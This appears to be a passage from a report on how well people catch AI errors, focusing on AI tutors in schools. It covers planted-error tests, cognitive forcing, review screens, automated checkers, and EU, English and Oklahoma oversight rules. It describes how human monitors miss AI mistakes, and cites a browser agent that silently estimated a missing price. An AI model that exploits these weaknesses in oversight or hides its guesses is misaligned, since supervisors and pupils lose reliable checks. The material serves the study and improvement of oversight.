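The effect on their decisions is much less clear. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The gap between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI did better on a second measure, which also accounted for their confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance, so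 he didn't pick the second one afterwards. Still, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* goes too far in calling the results "clear and striking".

Collins also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the percentage. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some". Collins expects that the difference in accuracy wouldn't replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

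A bigger problem for human supervision is that recruiters' interventions made decisions less accurate on balance. The better AI would have been right about 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters who used it were right 74.4% of the time. For every 100 applicants, they must have rejected about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model doesn't predict this. It assumes that checking always gives the right answer, so a recruiter with an AI can never do worse than the AI alone. But the model does predict that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. The recruiter checks an application only when the chance that the AI is wrong is above a threshold, which depends on how much effort checking takes. Say the threshold is 10%. If the AI has a 12% chance of error, the recruiter checks and gets the right answer. If a better AI has an 8% chance of error, the recruiter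 accepts its advice and is wrong 8% of the time.

The real recruiters were right only 72.3% of the time without help, so looking more closely did not guarantee that they would reach the right answer. The model fits a maths teacher better, because a teacher who works through an explanation of fractions will nearly always know whether it is right. The teacher's risk is failing to check, but the recruiters also risked overruling the AI when it was right.

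### Why some reviewers caught more

The experiments set people very different tasks, so the table can't rank one profession against another.

| Who reviewed | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers (Anthropic) | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| 20 primary care doctors (PcMED Project) | Errors in 4 of 18 replies to patients | About 33% |
| 36 people who knew Python (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Silent defects in 2 of 6 functions | 39% fixed |
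| 12 people with teaching experience (Dong and colleagues) | 26 false scores for teaching videos | 44% |
| 27 radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms | 20% to 46% rated correctly, depending on experience |
| 44 doctors with AI training (NEJM Clinician) | Mistakes in ChatGPT's suggestions | Not reported, but reasoning scores fell |
| 181 recruiters (Dell’Acqua) | The algorithm's own mistakes | Not reported |

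The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which errors were rarest. That fits the earlier research, but the testers also had the least reason to care and the easiest way to approve the work, which may have lowered the rate too.

Reviewers with more expertise catch more errors. In the Python experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the same pattern appears with the mammograms. A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Experience with AI tools did not have the same effect, since people who often handed tasks to AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did.

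But even experts missed many of the AI's errors. The most experienced radiologists misread more than half the mammograms for which the AI gave a wrong suggestion, and the doctors who missed the diabetic emergency were all practising physicians. Experience can also lead people to overrule a good AI. In Dell'Acqua's study, the more experienced recruiters gained more than the others from an AI that was right 75% of the time, but less than the others from one that was almost always right.

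It's harder to say how much the stakes matter, because none of these experiments varied them. The patients were fictitious and nobody was going to use the code. One of the Python participants said they made less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". A doctor with a real patient might read more carefully, but might also have 40 other messages waiting. Someone could test the effect of stakes by paying some reviewers much more than others for each error they catch.

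Whether people catch an error may depend most on how visible it is. Participants in the Python experiment fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and only 8% in another, a wider gap than the one between beginners and advanced programmers. The review of medical education reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Omissions can be especially hard to notice, because every sentence in a draft can be true even if the draft fails to tell a parent to go to hospital.

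But people can also miss an error in plain view if they don't read it. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on their screens. An AI tutor's false rule about inequalities is more like a silent defect. The teacher sees a run of answers marked correct, much as the programmers saw code that had passed its checks, and has to think of a question that would show the rule is wrong.

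## What makes human supervision work better?

Planting known errors in routine work is the best-supported way to help people notice rare mistakes, and it also shows how many they miss. Asking people to reach their own answer before they see the AI's has helped in some experiments. Clearer review screens have so far improved reviewers' speed and confidence more than their ability to catch errors. Software can take over much of the routine checking, but it may miss the same things as the AI it checks.

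### Planting errors on purpose

Real bombs are so rare that an airport security officer may never see one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. An officer who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Because of EU rules, many airports retrain officers who catch too few of these images, and the officers must pass a test before they screen bags again (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

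Officers at the airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats, double the 44% of planted errors that Dong and colleagues' reviewers caught in an AI's scores for teaching videos. But the officers have specialist training and look for a limited range of objects.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting extra targets in a search helps people find the real ones. In one experiment, 81 students searched screens full of letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens. They found 68.7% of these targets. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that always contained a target, the students found 74.4% of the targets on the ordinary screens, with hardly any false alarms.

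The gain depended on what the researchers planted. In another of their experiments, some students saw only one of the two letters on the extra screens, and they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets led people to look at similar shapes. If a tutoring company plants only arithmetic slips, its tutors may get better at spotting those but not at noticing when the AI has misread a pupil's answer.

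A tutor should also expect a smaller gain than the students got, because a quarter of the screens in the mixed session were planted, and no company would plant errors in a quarter of its tutors' drafts. At a realistic rate of planted errors, the main benefit is that the company learns how often its tutors catch them.

The planted errors have to look real. When 51 officers rated 600 of the airport's test images, they judged that about a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers could learn to spot these flaws instead of weapons. A tutoring company can reduce this problem by reusing mistakes its AI has made.

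Simpler remedies have often failed to eliminate people's tendency to miss rare targets. Becker and colleagues list several that failed, including a forced delay before answering and a display that showed people which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at. Having two people search helped in one study but not in another, and it doubles the labour.

### Deciding before looking

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion, and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third group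 saw it only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation followed the suggestion 64% of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct answers on these questions from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI got 49% right, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the questions, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy, presumably because people also rejected some good advice. The three versions didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most, so a company that wants happy users has a reason to leave those designs out.

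The AI can still influence people's final answers when they commit to their own answer first. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave about equal weight to their own estimate and the AI's. An expert who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically settle near 50%. The AI influenced them more under time pressure.

People can also stick to their first answer too firmly. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, reviewers scored each teaching video before they saw the AI's scores. They later revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was false and 17% where it was correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, but calls it an open question whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces the accountant's own mistakes.

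A newer experiment asked people questions instead of having them give a first answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed, and a third had to do both.

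The paper recommends the question about assumptions, but the evidence is weak. People who answered it accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than people who just clicked "Proceed". When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group with no question. Participants found the what-if question more helpful.

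A tutor supervising LearnLM who wrote a full reply before seeing its draft would have little need for the draft. Solving the pupil's maths problem first is much quicker, and gives the tutor an answer to check the draft against.

Many products add effort to rejecting an AI's output, whereas forcing adds it to approving. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one let more wrong figures through than the others did, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. Still, where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to let a supervisor reject an output without having to correct it immediately.

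In the same experiment, half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no consistent difference. A larger bonus might work better, but it can't give people knowledge they lack. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a number, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. People who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors than enthusiasts did, so a school might do well to choose a sceptic to check the AI's work.

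### Does supervising an AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that AI agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them.

They argue that people using an AI assistant have to pursue their own goals while judging a long, fast stream of plans and actions. Users therefore fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it reads well. As the assistant takes over more of the work, users practise less and understand less of what it is doing, a problem Bainbridge warned about in factory operators. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers train AI systems on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will produce more of that output and make careful review even harder.

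Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they reply, while an agent takes actions, and agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They partly agree with the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but point out that an explanation can raise trust without improving judgement, and that no interface can give an exhausted reviewer a break. They also dispute the claim that well-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete, because nobody has demonstrated such AI and training it on human preferences would rely on the same exhausted reviewers.

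There is good evidence that current products make supervision hard. The evidence of lasting harm is thinner. Much of it concerns AI use in general, such as an early study of brain activity in people writing essays, and some comes from users' own accounts. The feedback loop is plausible but remains a hypothesis. A more modest version of the objection about better AI also hasn't been fully answered. Once errors are rare and minor enough, a full human check isn't worth the effort, even if the AI is far from perfect.

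Their remedies include enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, and moving people between assisted and unassisted work. They give no figures for how much any of these would improve error detection. Tutors in the LearnLM trial already switched between the two kinds of work, but no group only supervised, so the trial can't show whether switching helped.

Switching would at least slow tutors down very little. At the speeds in Eedi's simulation, a tutor who handled a quarter of their chats without the AI would manage about 39 an hour instead of 41, a loss of roughly 4%, but would keep practising the skill they need to judge the AI's drafts. Classroom teachers already get that practice. They could swap transcripts with a colleague for a fresh view, but the colleague wouldn't know the pupils.

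### Fewer and larger decisions

Mitchell and colleagues recommend batching, in which the assistant finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together. A user who gets 100 permission requests a day and takes ten seconds on each spends nearly 17 minutes on them. The same time spread over five larger reviews would allow more than three minutes for each.

Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than requests to approve single actions, but that doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions. A plan to "remove old backups" can be sensible even if the command that carries it out deletes the wrong folder, and a review after the work is finished would reveal the mistake too late. Reviewing actions in batches therefore suits changes that the user can undo, while deletions and payments still need their own approval prompts.

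A school can have a teacher carefully check a set of explanations and practice questions once, before hundreds of pupils use them. A tutor's live messages can't be held and checked in batches, because the pupil is waiting. An hour of checking material in advance protects every pupil who later sees it, while the same time spent reading chats mostly reveals mistakes that pupils have already seen.

### A better screen

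Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tried to make an assistant's work easier to check (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft assistant that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study looked at the existing screen, which lists every step with screenshots. In one task, participants had the assistant calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Six times the assistant couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

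In the second study, participants judged finished work using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the assistant's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. But people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the assistant's process looked reasonable, which helps explain the gap, because a flowchart shows the process but hides mistakes within each step.

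The researchers then built a new screen around the checklist and linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. In the third study, each participant judged four answers on the old screen and four on the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
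| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. It rose from 73% on the old screen to 77% on the new one, which is 35 and 37 correct out of 48 judgements. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers on each screen, and that they accepted two more correct answers on the new one, which accounts for the whole difference.

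The new screen helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident in the answers they wrongly accepted. The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the assistant's own account, so if that account wrongly listed a requirement as met, the screen showed a tick.

The study was small, and participants could search the web themselves, which may have helped them on both screens. A busier person might gain more from the new design, but might also trust the ticks without checking them.

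### Letting software check first

Few people would check every figure in every document, but software can check every output without getting bored. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, far more than people did. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, an AI reviewer caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up only one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine, enough to cover the whole brief.

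That reviewer had the original company accounts to compare with the draft. A checker without a reliable source may repeat the first AI's mistake, especially if both are the same model. Using a different company's model reduces this risk, and an answer key or a calculator removes it for many maths questions.

Even different models can miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An AI tutor can also make errors of omission, such as teaching a rule without its exception or failing to tell a distressed child where to get help.

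Pooling the systems clearly helped, but Litvak didn't count false alarms. Each extra checker brings its own, and somebody has to read them.

A good software checker also leaves few errors for a human to find. If 1% of chats contain an error and the software flags 90% of those chats, only about one in 1,000 of the chats it passes contains an error. A person who reads the passed chats will almost never find anything, and will probably stop looking carefully. It makes more sense to give that person the flagged chats, plus a small random sample of the rest to look for errors the software missed.

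### A weekly plan for one teacher

Suppose a maths teacher has 150 pupils in five classes, and each pupil has two chats a week with an AI tutor. At 600 words a chat, reading all 300 would take 12 hours a week, but the school sets aside one 50-minute period.

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Look through quiz results marked with a fixed answer key | 10 |
| Read eight chats chosen at random | 24 |
| Read up to four chats with non-urgent flags | 12 |
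| Note what to reteach and what to report to the provider | 4 |

In three minutes, a teacher can solve the pupil's problem and then read a typical chat. Solving the problem first is a simple form of cognitive forcing. A computer should pick the random chats, because a teacher would tend to choose pupils they already worry about. If more than four flags arrive, the school should find extra time for them. Otherwise flags will gradually take up the time meant for random chats, and the teacher will see only the chats that the software flags. Urgent flags, such as talk of suicide, can't wait for the weekly period and need a named person to respond the same day.

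Over four weeks, the teacher reads 32 random chats. The head of maths secretly replaces two of them with altered copies of old chats. One copy might contain a false rule, and in the other the AI might mark a correct answer wrong. The kinds of error should change each month. At the end of the month, the teacher learns which chats were planted and what was wrong with them. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, this kind of feedback improved detection overall.

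Planting two errors a month gives each teacher 20 in a ten-month school year, so one teacher's detection rate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Six maths teachers together would have 120, and a margin of about 9 points. The combined rate is precise enough to judge the department's supervision, but the individual rates are too imprecise to rank its teachers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse such monitoring for performance reviews, and the small number of errors per teacher is another reason to avoid this.

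The 30 real chats show how well the AI tutor is working in general. If a problem appears in a share p of all chats, the chance that a random sample of n chats includes at least one example is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem occurs in 1% of chats and a teacher reads a random sample of 30 in a month, the chance that the sample includes at least one example is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, so the teacher will probably not see the problem that month.

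| Share of chats with the problem | One teacher, one month (30 chats) | Six teachers, one month (180 chats) | One teacher, ten months (300 chats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 16% | 26% |

A month's sample will thus usually reveal common faults, such as an AI tutor that keeps giving away answers, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a teacher finds nothing wrong in 30 chats, a problem could still affect almost 10% of all chats. Six teachers who use the same AI tutor can learn much more by pooling their notes, without any extra reading.

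These figures assume that the teacher recognises the problem whenever it appears. If the teacher notices it only half the time, the chance of finding a 1% problem in a month falls from 26% to 14%. The department can use the planted errors to estimate roughly how large this correction should be.

When the teacher finds a problem in the sample, they should search the other transcripts for the same topic and reteach it to the whole class, since a problem in 1% of the month's 1,200 chats affects about 12 of them. The sample offers almost no protection against a serious problem in a single chat, because the teacher has only a 2.5% chance of reading that chat. A child who mentions abuse to the AI tutor depends on the alerts, and on adults who notice that something is wrong without reading the chat.

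## What does the law ask of the human supervisor?

Rules in the EU, England and Oklahoma call for a person to supervise AI in schools, but none sets what share of the AI's errors or harmful messages that person must catch. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties, which start in December 2027 and will probably not apply to most AI tutors.

### What the EU requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, a legal class of AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

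Article 14 also requires providers to enable supervisors "to remain aware" of automation bias. An on-screen warning might be enough to comply, but awareness does little to counter the bias. Even doctors who had taken a course on AI scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted mistakes.

Under *Article 26*, a school that deploys a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system has become dangerous. The school may organise its own staff, so it can decide how many pupils one teacher supervises unless the provider's instructions set a limit.

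Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. The provider must make supervisors aware of this bias, but the school decides how many chats a teacher has to follow and what else the teacher is doing at the time. The research on complacency suggests that the school's decisions matter more than a warning.

### The law covers graders but probably not tutors

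*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026) lists the four high-risk uses in education: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. An ordinary AI tutor could really only fall under the second.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples from its draft guidelines, mostly treats AI tools as high-risk when they help decide grades. A tool that proposes exam grades is high-risk even if a teacher makes the final decision. So is a learning assistant whose reports help the teacher decide end-of-term grades. The Commission excludes from the high-risk category a language app that pupils use by choice and that leads to no qualification. It also excludes a learning companion for pupils with dyslexia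 or autism that adapts the lesson and informs the teacher, provided its purpose isn't to grade or assess them. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, summarises the excluded group as "purely formative assessment", meaning feedback that helps a pupil learn without counting towards a final decision.

By that standard, a tutor like LearnLM would probably not be high-risk in an EU school. It could become high-risk if its provider advertised it as a tool to help with grading.

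The line is open to challenge. The Act's wording includes the evaluation of learning outcomes "when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", and a tutor that marks a pupil's answers and then picks the next exercise arguably does that. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

If the Commission's reading is correct, the law requires a trained supervisor where mistakes are easier to notice. A pupil can see an unfair grade and complain, but wouldn't know to complain about a false rule about inequalities learned from an AI tutor. On that reading, Article 14 doesn't oblige the tutor's provider to make supervision possible.

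Software that alerts adults may not be covered either. The Commission says a system that watches corridors and canteens for bullying falls outside the rule on cheating because it doesn't monitor tests. The same reasoning seems to exclude a scanner that looks for signs of distress in pupils' chats.

### General chatbots and parents

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a chatbot offered for almost any purpose is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows teachers grading exams with the chatbot. ChatGPT could therefore be high-risk because a teacher might use it to grade essays, but a teenager's conversation with it about self-harm is not one of the listed education uses.

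If a school takes a chatbot that isn't high-risk and sets it up to mark exams, the school may take on the provider's legal duties as well as the deployer's.

A parent has neither set of duties. The EU AI Act doesn't count private users as deployers, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a separate clause that exempts them from deployers' obligations. This is sensible, since few people would want the law to punish a parent for missing an email from OpenAI. But Article 26 also protects supervisors by requiring their employers to train and support them. Parents get no such help, and neither do people at home who have to confirm an assistant's purchases.

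### Not before December 2027

The education duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Even then, the Act will cover systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, presumably including many state schools, must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

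One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law, so the standards will largely determine what "effectively" means in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, so they could still include a test of whether supervisors notice errors.

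### England and Oklahoma

England already has standards that cover AI tutors by name. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), last updated in January 2026, is guidance mainly for companies that sell AI products to schools. Under this guidance, a product should record what pupils type and what the AI replies. It should also alert a supervisor when a pupil looks for harmful content or discloses a possible safeguarding problem, and look for signs of distress, such as a jump in night-time use.

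Before the product starts working, the school has to enter the contact details of its safeguarding lead, who receives the high-risk alerts. That is better than Khanmigo's arrangement, which doesn't settle who should respond. The standards also call for reports that don't overburden staff, including figures on how often each pupil gets the AI to do the thinking. A teacher wouldn't learn from any of these alerts or reports that the AI had explained fractions wrongly.

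The department wants suppliers to provide "sufficient evidence" that their products meet the standards. A demanding school could use this to ask what share of worrying chats a product flags. But the standards set no minimum share, and they do not require evidence about what the supervisor does after a chat is flagged. High-risk alerts have to arrive "within an agreed timescale", which could be five minutes or a day.

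Statutory guidance quoted in *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools 2026* (2026) says that schools in England must have suitable filtering and monitoring systems and "regularly review their effectiveness". This comes closer than the other rules to requiring evidence that supervision works. A school could review its system seriously by sending a worrying message from a dummy pupil account and timing the response, or it could just hold a short meeting and record that everything seems fine. Smoothwall, which sells monitoring software, reports in *The 2026 DfE Filtering and Monitoring Standards* a new paragraph for 2026 telling schools that introduce generative AI to assess the risks. The paragraph it quotes doesn't require schools to buy monitoring software.

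Oklahoma's law is broader. Taken literally, its duty to "supervise, and review" covers every exchange with an AI tutor, which would mean two hours of reading per lesson in the earlier example of a class of 30. It's unclear whether a teacher who glances at a summary satisfies the law, because the phrase doesn't define a review. The danger of such a rule is that nearly every teacher will have failed to meet it when something goes wrong.

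### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things people do badly, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also make flawed systems acceptable because they seem to deal with the risk. A school board that wouldn't let an unreliable AI grade exams alone may approve its use once someone promises that a teacher will check every grade.

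The second criticism depends on the first, because if teachers caught nearly every bad grade, the board would be right to feel reassured by the promise. The experiments with planted errors mostly support Green, since reviewers usually caught fewer than half. But Green wrote mainly about government decisions, such as those in criminal justice and welfare, where an official often can't know the right answer when deciding. Maths teachers usually can work out the right answer, so the problem in tutoring is more often that they don't have time to check the work.

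Green wants to keep human oversight but require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The agency would then submit its case to the public for approval. For an AI tutor, the provider or the school would have to show, before the first lesson, how often the supervisor catches the tutor's mistakes.

### A warning and the power to overrule

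The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

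About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from one that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

The professionals with the biased AI had much of what Article 14 requires. The researchers showed them how the AI weighed each characteristic, warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and left them free to ignore it. Yet they were as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair AI. People who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the biased AI led people to discriminate against women and Italians.

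Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't just approving its suggestions. A manager looking at the logs would have seen them overrule the AI often, but its bias still affected their choices.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The pay may explain part of the result, because it rewarded picking productive applicants and most people would have earned more by always following either AI. The experiment therefore shows that a warning and the power to overrule the AI weren't enough to prevent discrimination, but it didn't test how well people would do if preventing it were their job. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance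 on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### Who gets the blame

A supervisor who can't catch most errors can still be held responsible for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this problem after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator led the operators to believe that a stuck-open valve had closed, and much of the blame fell on them.

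The crash in Tempe fits this description quite well. Federal investigators faulted both Uber and the operator, but prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The operator deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed the job.

It therefore matters whom a rule makes responsible. Under the EU's Act, if a school asks an untrained teacher to supervise a high-risk system, the school breaks the law, not the teacher. Oklahoma's phrase puts the duty on educators, and Google's help page puts it on the user. Neither the teacher nor the user can redesign the product, and teachers often can't decide how many pupils they supervise.

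### What else a person in the loop is for

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it and respecting the dignity of the people it affects. A pupil who fails an exam that an AI graded should be able to talk to someone who will listen and explain, even if that person agrees with the AI.

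Human review is particularly useful for appeals, because the pupil has already pointed to a possible error. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 grades and 10 are wrong. Half the pupils with a wrong grade appeal, and so do 2% of those with a correct one. The teacher gets about 25 appeals, of which 5 are justified. A teacher who handles appeals therefore finds an error in one case in five, compared with one in 100 for a teacher who checks every grade, and has much more reason to look carefully. This defence of oversight is convincing for grades but doesn't help much with tutoring, because a pupil who believes a false explanation won't appeal against it.

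A legal duty can also push companies to build better tools. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for the screen the supervisor uses, and a provider that could leave everything to the user would have less reason to improve it. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a redesigned screen may not help people catch more errors, so a regulator would have to measure what supervisors catch to know whether the duty had worked.

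### A duty that a company could fail

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a product has a stop button, but needs an experiment to find out whether people press it in time.

The most direct duty would be a minimum detection rate for planted errors. Suppose the law required tutors who approve an AI's messages to catch at least half of them. A company whose tutors caught 60 out of 100 would just pass, because the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If they caught 55%, the company would need about 400 planted errors to show that the true rate was above half. Few schools could run a test of that size, so the duty should fall on the provider or the tutoring company. Someone independent should choose the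 errors, because the company could plant easy ones. The company should also have to report false alarms, because a tutor could catch every error by rejecting every draft.

A staffing requirement is easier to inspect. The AI Act already has one for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must separately confirm it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each person caught half the false matches, and they didn't tend to miss the same ones, a quarter would get through.

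For tutors, the obvious limit is on the number of chats open at once. The LearnLM team's simulation measured only speed, so it can't show where that limit should be. A regulator could have companies plant errors while tutors handle one, two, three or four chats, then set the limit at the highest number at which tutors still catch the required share of errors.

Alerts need a response deadline. A rule might require a named adult to open 95% of urgent alerts within 30 minutes, at any hour when pupils can use the product. An average response time would be a poor substitute. If a school opens 19 alerts in five minutes each and the twentieth after three days, its average is 3.7 hours, which reflects neither the usual response nor the dangerous delay. Schools could test themselves with unannounced alerts, some of which should arrive on a Saturday night. If nobody can respond then, the school could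 switch off the tutor at weekends or send the alerts to parents.

Some products would fail these tests no matter how hard their supervisors tried. A school should use such a product only if it would be safe enough without supervision.
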